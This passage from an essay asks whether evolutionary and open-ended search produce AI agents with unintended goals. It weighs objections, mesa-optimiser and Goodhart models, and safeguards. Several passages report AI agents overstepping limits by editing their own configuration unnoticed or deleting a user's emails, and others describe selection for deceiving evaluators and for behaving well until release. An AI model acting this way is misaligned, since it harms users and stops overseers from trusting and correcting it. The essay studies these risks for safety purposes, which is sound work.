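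Pope estimates how much learning this wasted. A brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once people could teach one another, some of that learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, human knowledge would grow about 100,000 times faster than evolution could add to it. In Pope's view, this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly, without assuming that intelligence generally tends to leap ahead of the process that created it.

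AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their compute into training one large model, whose weights keep what it learns, and much less into searching over ways to train it. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much compute in total to tune GPT-4's design as it used for the final training run. An AI therefore couldn't get a billionfold gain by keeping learning that developers now discard.

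The same structure affects the argument about goals. In his warning, Soares treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, as if people had learned their goals in the first and carried them into the second. But nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. According to Pope, modern people are new training runs of the same learning system on different experiences, so it is no surprise that they turned out differently from their ancestors. An AI developer, by contrast, trains a model and then releases that same model.

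Pope writes that to repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to build a learner whose rewards were not defined in terms of human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and never intervene. He thinks no sensible developer would do this, even one interested only in capability.

The best reply to Pope's objection is that goals can diverge without this two-level structure. The agents that kept collecting useless shields in Shah and colleagues' grid world had no inner learner whose knowledge was lost when it died, and they were the same agents in training and in the test. Any process that selects on behaviour, whether it acts on genes or directly on weights, can leave several goals equally consistent with the behaviour it selects. Pope's objection weakens the human case as evidence about AI, but the grid world is still evidence for the same worry.

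His argument about sudden leaps holds up better, with an exception that he partly concedes. AI systems could speed up AI research, or produce and refine the data that later models learn from. Pope considers the second riskier because a model's values come largely from its data, although he expects the risks to be manageable. Coding agents that save notes from earlier tasks already pass on some of what they learn. When Shao and colleagues gave an agent its own notes, it refused far fewer harmful requests, so such notes can change behaviour that developers trained into the model.

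### Byrnes's objection about who designs the learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that people will not build advanced AI by an outer search of this kind. Evolution had to discover the brain's learning algorithm, whereas developers write the learning algorithm themselves and at most let an automatic search adjust parts of it. If so, evolution's relationship to people is a poor model for developers' relationship to AI.

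The amount of compute such a search would need supports him. At Cotra's figure of $10^{15}$ operations per second, 20 years of activity in a human brain takes about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A compute budget the size of GPT-6 Astra's would cover only about 1,600 such 20-year runs. The simple genetic algorithm that learned Atari games tested 1,000 networks in every generation, so at that rate the budget would run out before the end of the second generation.

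The best reply is that an outer search doesn't have to start from nothing. Random mutation needs huge numbers of candidates, but a language model can propose changes to an existing design that often work. ASI-Arch tested 1,773 network designs, each on a tiny model. Eureka searched for the reward functions that robots learn from, which is close to what evolution did when it shaped human desires. As such searches get cheaper to run, developers may rely on them for larger parts of a learning system.

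These systems still differ from evolution in a way that supports Byrnes. People chose the tasks, and both systems produce code that a person can read before using it. A developer who reads an evolved reward function may notice that it rewards the wrong thing, whereas nobody checked our ancestors' genes. That advantage shrinks if the code becomes too long or strange to understand.

### Cannell's objection about human numbers

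Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that how widely people have spread their genes matters more than whether they think about doing so. He estimates that there are more than 10,000 times as many copies of human genes as of a typical great ape species' genes. By that standard, an AI that served human interests as well as people have served their genes would be a great success.

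Cannell also argues that if growing intelligence usually turned animals away from reproduction, the fossil record might contain species that built cities and then died out because they stopped having young, but nobody has found any. He adds that contraception is thousands of years old and that some people care strongly about continuing their family line. If too many others stopped having children, genes that encourage this concern would spread.

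Commenters on the post reply that Cannell has chosen the wrong measure of success, because selection acts mainly on a gene's share of the population, not on its total number of copies. Suppose a gene gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but every copy lowers everyone's chances of reproducing. The gene will spread through the whole species even if the population shrinks. A gene with the opposite effects will disappear, even though it would have made the population larger. Selection was therefore not favouring a large population, and people who choose to have fewer children than they could raise are failing if success is measured by their genes' share of the population.

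Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans have done well by any reasonable measure. Human goals did diverge from the selection criterion, but he is right that the result wasn't a disaster by that criterion, since most people still want children and look after them.

The lack of ruined animal cities is weaker evidence. As far as anyone knows, only our lineage has developed advanced technology, so there is one case to observe, and it isn't over. Humans' past success also came when they had few ways to satisfy their desires without reproducing. Birth rates have fallen in many of the countries where people have the most control over how many children they have. Selection may eventually reverse this, but that would take generations, and technology changes within one. The main concern with an AI is how it behaves once it has new options, and a good record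 from before then is little evidence of that.

### When an AI really is evolved

Byrnes's objection mostly no longer applies if developers do build an AI by evolutionary search, because it was a prediction that they wouldn't. His point about cost still applies, but only as a reason to expect few such systems.

Pope's objection is weaker for Eureka, but not for a genetic algorithm that mutates a network's weights. Eureka passes on reward functions from one round to the next but not the skills of the agents trained with them, which are lost much as our ancestors' learning was. If someone later used the winning reward function to train agents in a different world, those agents would, like modern people, have inherited rewards and new experiences. In the genetic algorithm, a child inherits its parent's complete behaviour with small changes, and there is no lifetime learning to lose. Developers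 can also stop the search or change the rewards in either kind of system, which no one did during human evolution.

Cannell's objection is weakest in worlds without an explicit score, such as Tierra, where any thriving population counts as a success by his standard. But the designer of an AI usually wants it to do something useful, and agents can multiply without doing that. If the search has an explicit score, a high score is more reassuring, though it still doesn't show which of several possible goals led to it.

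## Does a stronger search make an unspecified goal more likely?

A high score leaves open which goal an agent has, and the AI safety argument about stronger searches starts from that gap. It has four steps:

1. A search keeps agents because of what they do in tests, whatever their reasons.
2. Many different goals lead to the same behaviour in those tests.
3. More search makes it likelier that the winner is a planner, an agent that chooses actions by predicting their results.
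4. Nothing in the selection picks out the goal that the designer intended, so the planner may well pursue a different one.

The agents that went on collecting useless shields are good evidence for steps 1 and 2. Only step 3 depends on how strong the search is, and the risk also depends on how often planners end up with the wrong goal:

$$P(\text{planner with unintended goal}) = P(\text{planner}) \times P(\text{unintended goal} \mid \text{planner}).$$

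A stronger search could make an unintended goal more or less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra compute raises the chance of getting a planner from 10 to 80 per cent, and that half of all planners have an unintended goal. The risk of getting a planner with an unintended goal then rises from 5 to 40 per cent. But if some of the compute is used for more varied tests, and these cut the share of planners with unintended goals to 5 per cent, the risk falls to 4 per cent.

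### When a search favours a planner

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. A trained network could be an optimiser, and its objective would then be whatever had worked in training.

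Some tasks don't need this. A few fixed rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues expect inner search to be most useful when an agent meets many different situations, and they illustrate why with a simple model. The total effort available for each situation is

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Here $P$ is the effort of the outer search, measured in bits, each of which halves the remaining options. $N$ is the number of situations that need different behaviour, $x$ is the effort the agent puts into each one, and $f(x)$ is the effort the outer search needs to build that ability. The outer search must divide its remaining effort among all $N$ situations, while the agent can put all of $x$ into the one it faces.

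If $P$ is 1,000 and $f(x)$ is $20x$ (invented figures), the results are:

| Situations | No inner search | 30 bits of inner search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 70 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 34 |

Inner search is worthwhile only when there are more than 20 situations, and raising $P$ tenfold doesn't change that threshold. Extra compute would matter more if the ability to search took a large fixed amount of optimization that a weak outer search couldn't supply. Hubinger and colleagues warn that their assumptions are questionable, but under the model, step 3 seems more plausible for a search that keeps adding new tasks, as POET does, than for a longer run on one task.

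A preference for short programs could also favour inner search. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a search that rewards short programs might find the general method even if it tests programs on only one maze. Memory helps too, because it lets an agent continue a calculation from one moment to the next.

The forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that short programs can be very slow. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, and any it uses to compare options can't be used to produce a better direct response. The post therefore expects training to produce large collections of rules of thumb more often than inner searches. It makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

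John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replies that general problem-solving doesn't require checking huge numbers of options, and that people mostly break a problem into parts and look for analogies. The post's author would hardly call that search, so part of the dispute is about what the word means. The author also accepts that training could produce agents that represent a desired outcome and act to reduce the distance from it, as a thermostat does. Such an agent could have an unspecified goal without searching, so the objection is a reason to think one type of planner is less likely, but it doesn't remove the problem.

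### Evolution compared with gradient descent

Natural selection may favour inner search more than gradient descent does. DNA specifies a brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues think this "information funnel" favours brains with short descriptions. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, in networks with far more weights than they need. A commenter on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* replies that the funnel matters less than this suggests, because planning is useful however the genes encode the brain.

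Most of the computer searches described so far have no such funnel. Evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm that learned Atari games change the weights directly. Langdon's genetic programs grew to billions of instructions, so evolution doesn't favour short programs unless something penalises length. In this respect, many artificial kinds of evolution are more like gradient descent than natural selection is.

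Program search with language models is a different case. One of the circle-packing programs improved most when it started to call a numerical optimiser, and AlphaEvolve's search mode is designed to evolve programs that search. These programs fit the definition of an optimiser, but a person can read their objective in the code. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* suggests that systems that write code may be riskier than trained networks, because human programmers like explicit searches with simple objectives.

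The search also has to be able to find a planner. A planner may need many working parts before it does better than a set of habits, so a search that accepts only small improvements could miss it. Hubinger and colleagues group gradient descent and genetic algorithms together on this point. Keeping weak candidates in an archive might help evolution get past this obstacle. Tolerating temporary losses might also help, and Avida needed to do so to reach EQU. Gradient descent, however, gets much more information from each test. Nobody has fairly compared how often the two methods produce planners.

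Once a planner exists, both methods have the same difficulty giving it the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect it to pursue a proxy instead, meaning something that usually accompanies a high score. One is that a proxy takes less thinking to pursue. A child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing its toe, but a child who cared only about spreading its genes would first have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Another is that possible proxies far outnumber intended goals, so some proxy will probably be simpler than the intended goal.

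They add that a search that improves an agent step by step will probably find a proxy first, because using the intended goal requires the agent to understand how the proxy leads to it. More training might correct the goal, but there is no pressure to do so if the proxy already earns a perfect score on every test.

### A model of selection on a flawed score

A small calculation shows how far to trust additional search when the score is imperfect. Each candidate's score is the sum of its true value $V$ and an error $E$. $V$ and $E$ are independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search draws $N$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

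Since $V$ and $E$ vary equally, half of the winner's score comes from each on average. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. If $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the winner's expected true value is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{winner}}]=\frac{\sqrt2\,m_N}{2}=\frac{m_N}{\sqrt2}.$$

| Candidates | Expected score | Expected true value | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
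| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 1 billion | 8.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

True value keeps rising as the search grows, so the flawed score is still worth using, but the winner's score is twice its true value. With a perfect evaluator, the best of only a thousand candidates would have a true value of 3.2, almost as much as the flawed score achieves with a million. If the errors were three times as spread out, the winner from a million candidates would have a true value of about 1.5 and an error of about 13.8, so only a tenth of its score would be true value.

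These results depend on extreme errors being very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that more selection can be useless when errors are heavy-tailed, which makes extreme errors much more common. If the errors have heavy enough tails and true value has lighter ones, the expected true value of candidates above a cut-off score returns to the average as the cut-off rises, because the highest scores go to candidates with very large errors and ordinary value.

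For example, suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. A larger search then picks a winner with a far higher score but a slightly lower true value, on average. With a thousand candidates, the winner has an expected error of about 56 and a true value of about 0.08. With a million, the expected error is about 1,770 and the true value is only 0.003.

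Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, networks trained to score a language model's answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Programs that evaluate code may be less safe. The database flaw described at the start appeared in only two runs but multiplied their scores. Two cases can't establish the shape of a distribution, but a heavy tail would produce rare, very large errors like these.

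Capping the score prevents a single error from growing without limit, but the search can no longer distinguish between candidates that reach the cap. The assumption that errors are independent of real quality is also weak, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. If candidates have to give up real quality to exploit a flaw, stronger selection could make them worse even when errors are light-tailed.

Errors can also pass from parent to child, which a model of independent draws leaves out. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their successors while people decide how much computing power each program gets. If deceiving the evaluators gets a program more computing power than its real ability alone would, evolution selects for both ability and deception. Harris treats the programs purely as mechanisms, so the deception doesn't have to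 be intentional.

More generations don't guarantee higher fitness in Harris's model, since every program might design a slightly worse successor. To prove that fitness approaches its highest reachable value, Harris has to assume that fitness is bounded and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants like itself. In the long run, the performance of a program's descendants matters, rather than its own score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents on a similar principle.

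### Why scores don't settle the question of goals

In the calculation above, $V$ measures how well a candidate achieves what the designer wanted in the tests, not what it would pursue elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get the same $V$, even if it is measured without error. If later doors are blue and other objects are red, the first agent goes to the doors and the second goes to the red objects.

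Even tests that show what is being rewarded may not select for agents with that goal. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the score depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light, not the button. But an agent whose goal is light and an agent whose goal is to press buttons both press as often as they can, so selection favors neither.

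More candidates therefore don't change the odds between goals that lead to identical behaviour. If nine in ten of the planners with perfect scores have the wrong goal, picking one from a million of them is as risky as picking one from ten. Mazes with blue doors would improve the odds, as longer episodes did for the agents with shields.

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, more varied tests make planners more useful to the search but also expose more wrong goals. Which effect is larger depends on whether the new tests distinguish between the goals that matter. A thousand new mazes with red doors would reward better planning but wouldn't test what a planner does when the doors are blue.

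### What each scaling outcome implies

If a search stops improving early, it may never produce a planner. That would weaken step 3 for that search, but not for a later one with a better design. Unspecified goals could still appear, because simple agents can have them too. Running the search for longer might also change the agents' goals without improving their scores. When many candidates have the same score, random changes can accumulate in traits that don't affect it, as they did in the inherited judgements of Ackley and Littman's agents. So a flat score curve isn't evidence that the agents' goals have stopped changing.

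Slow power-law growth, like that of Lenski's bacteria, gives people more time to examine each generation. But a smooth average can hide sudden changes in ability, such as the one that let a population of those bacteria feed on citrate. A developer who expected planning to appear gradually might test for it too rarely. The number of processors is also a poor measure of how close a search is to producing planning, because when a search only compares candidates, its speedup grows only logarithmically with population size once populations are very large.

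But if results improve mainly when a better language model supplies the variants, step 3 no longer depends on the number of generations, because such a model can often already plan when the evolutionary search begins. The model may also have goals, or habits that look like goals, from its own training, and a search over scaffolds doesn't retrain it.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry attributes apparent deception in current models to their having learned from human writing. He thinks a language model produces deceptive text when the situation resembles a story in which someone would deceive. That is plausible, but search still matters because it can select the prompts, notes and workflows that bring out one tendency instead of another. Evolved workflows have already made a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

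To test whether an unwanted aim came from the model's training or from the search, researchers could put several other models into the evolved scaffold and put the original model back into the starting scaffold. If the aim appears with the original model in both scaffolds, the model's training is the likelier source. If it appears with every model, but only in the evolved scaffold, the search probably produced it. If it appears only when the original model runs in the evolved scaffold, that would show that selection had brought out something the model already had.

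### Controlled breeding and open ecosystems

In all of these cases, people still decide which candidates reproduce. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the abstract of a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, calls this a "breeder" scenario. In its "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems copy themselves in an open environment, and selection favors whatever helps them persist. The abstract cites decades of digital experiments in which selfish replication led to cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems.

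Tierra is one of these. Its parasites appeared very early in a run, so an ecosystem doesn't need a strong search to produce behaviour that its designer never chose. Step 4 also becomes stronger, because no part of the selection depends on what anyone intended. But Tierra's programs had no plans, so they are evidence about selfish behaviour, not selfish goals.

Imperfect controls can select for ways around them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a filter deletes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only 90 per cent of a rare variant's, and the survivors multiply back to the original total. The ratio of variants to ordinary copies rises tenfold each round. A variant that starts at one in a thousand is about as common as the ordinary copies after three rounds.

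Müller, Steels and Szathmáry believe current research is moving towards such ecosystems, and they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry replies that people chose its benchmarks and its rule for reproduction, so its agents are still being bred. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich compare this breeding to the domestication of animals, which has mostly made them more docile. Boudry is clearly right about the Darwin Gödel Machine, since none of its agents can reproduce outside the program that runs them.

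The comparison with domestication is weaker. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk or fur, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, the trait that people rely on in themselves to stay in control. Boudry answers that chess programs became far stronger than human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program plans only over moves on a board, while an AI system that operates computers has many more ways to affect the people supervising it.

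Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can test only what a system does, and could miss rare but catastrophic failures. Testing can indeed miss such failures, since a system that fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses has a 90 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that selecting on outward behaviour carries some risk, but says that animal breeders did the same for thousands of years.

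His larger objection is that "goal" has two meanings. Evolved animals have lasting drives tied to their own survival, while the goals of current AI systems are narrow and depend on the situation. He doubts that lasting drives would appear without a very long period of selection in the wild. His argument is a good reason not to assume that a capable AI wants to survive, but it is less reassuring about unspecified goals in general, because an agent can do damage while pursuing something as narrow as collecting shields.

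The two sides agree that people shouldn't release self-replicating AI agents, but they disagree about how near the danger is and how bad it would be. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and that their abilities are improving quickly. Computer viruses can't plan, so their record is limited evidence about agents that can.

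### Safeguards and their limits

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three things that can differ in an open-ended search: what the designer ideally wants, the incentives built into the search, and the incentives of the agents it produces. In an ordinary search, the designer tries to define a score that captures the ideal, whereas the designer of an open-ended search sets up conditions that might lead to something good, which is more like regulating an economy than designing a product.

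This creates a conflict between creativity and control. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that a gap between what the search selects for and what the agents value can be desirable. People value art, justice and friendship partly because they don't live only to reproduce. But people judge that outcome by their own values, and designers might not approve of what their agents come to value instead.

They suggest measuring how predictable a search is by stopping it, making several copies, and continuing each with different random numbers. If the copies soon produce very different agents, a safety test on one is weak evidence about the others. They also propose a benchmark for MAP-Elites in which the search must find good solutions for certain cells of the archive without ever finding good ones for a forbidden set of cells. This would test whether a designer can steer a search away from dangerous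 results before it produces them, though only if someone can list the dangers in advance.

Another option is to breed evolved agents for good behaviour afterwards. Foxes became tame in about 30 generations of selective breeding, which suggests that evolved agents can sometimes be corrected later. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and had no effect on the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues say they can offer few confident recommendations.

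Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, concentrate on why safety checks expire. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from a product $A$ of the search, and let $\epsilon$ be the most they will accept. A check made at time $t$ fails to cover the future if

$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon$$

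for some later time $t^*>t'>t$. A search that keeps producing new things gives its observers little reason to assume that the next product will resemble those they checked.

Agents that can edit their own instructions already have a version of this problem. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent built with OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents, that scheduled a nightly task to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Its owner didn't notice the change in behaviour for two weeks. When another OpenClaw agent's memory filled up, it lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting a user's emails. Both agents did this without a new goal, so keeping instructions intact is a separate problem from choosing the right goal.

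Sheth and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, in which lightweight automatic checks pass suspicious cases to more intensive ones and finally to people. They also suggest limiting how much each product may differ from the last, so that people have time to understand it. Both measures slow the search. Sheth and colleagues argue that no system can maximise speed, novelty and safety together, but they don't measure the trade-off. Hughes and colleagues, who want to build open-ended AI, say that safety work has to proceed alongside its development, since the right solutions may depend on a system's design.

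Open-ended search can also improve safety, for example by generating unusual tests that reveal an agent's weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues agree but add that the same methods can produce failures outside the range anyone has tested. Unusual tests would be most useful for checking an agent's goal if they were designed so that pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a likely proxy led to different behavior.

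Harris's simpler proposal is to let programs reproduce according to objective, bounded tests instead of human judgement. Programs would then gain nothing by persuading a human judge, but they could still exploit a flawed test. The grid world that produced the shield collectors already had an objective score.

Selecting agents by their internal workings would address their goals more directly. Hubinger and colleagues consider this desirable but beyond the methods available when they wrote. The inspection would also become part of the selection, as Ofria's test in Avida did, so agents could evolve to pass it without being safe. Limiting an agent's thinking time makes inner search less useful, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that any planner that still appears is more likely to rely on a proxy, because proxies save time.

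Isolation reduces the damage a bad agent can do during the search but not after release. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) raises the possibility that a deceptive system would behave well until its developers released it. An agent would need to recognise the test to do this deliberately, although Avida's programs did something similar without any understanding.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to check whether a system could start to evolve by itself. They list five properties: it can create new copies, changes persist in those copies, it has ways of producing variation, something selects among the variants, and it has access to the outside world. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents don't decide when to make copies. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but propose bans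 and requirements, such as a ban on systems buying cloud computing independently and a requirement to specify shutdown tests in advance, so a regulator would still have to decide how much variation or access is too much.

They also want developers to record each agent's ancestry, including its prompts, memories, tools and model versions. Developers can't identify a goal from these records alone. But if they also kept working copies of the ancestors, as Lenski's team does with frozen bacteria, they could run old and new agents in the same unfamiliar test and find the generation in which their behaviour first diverged.
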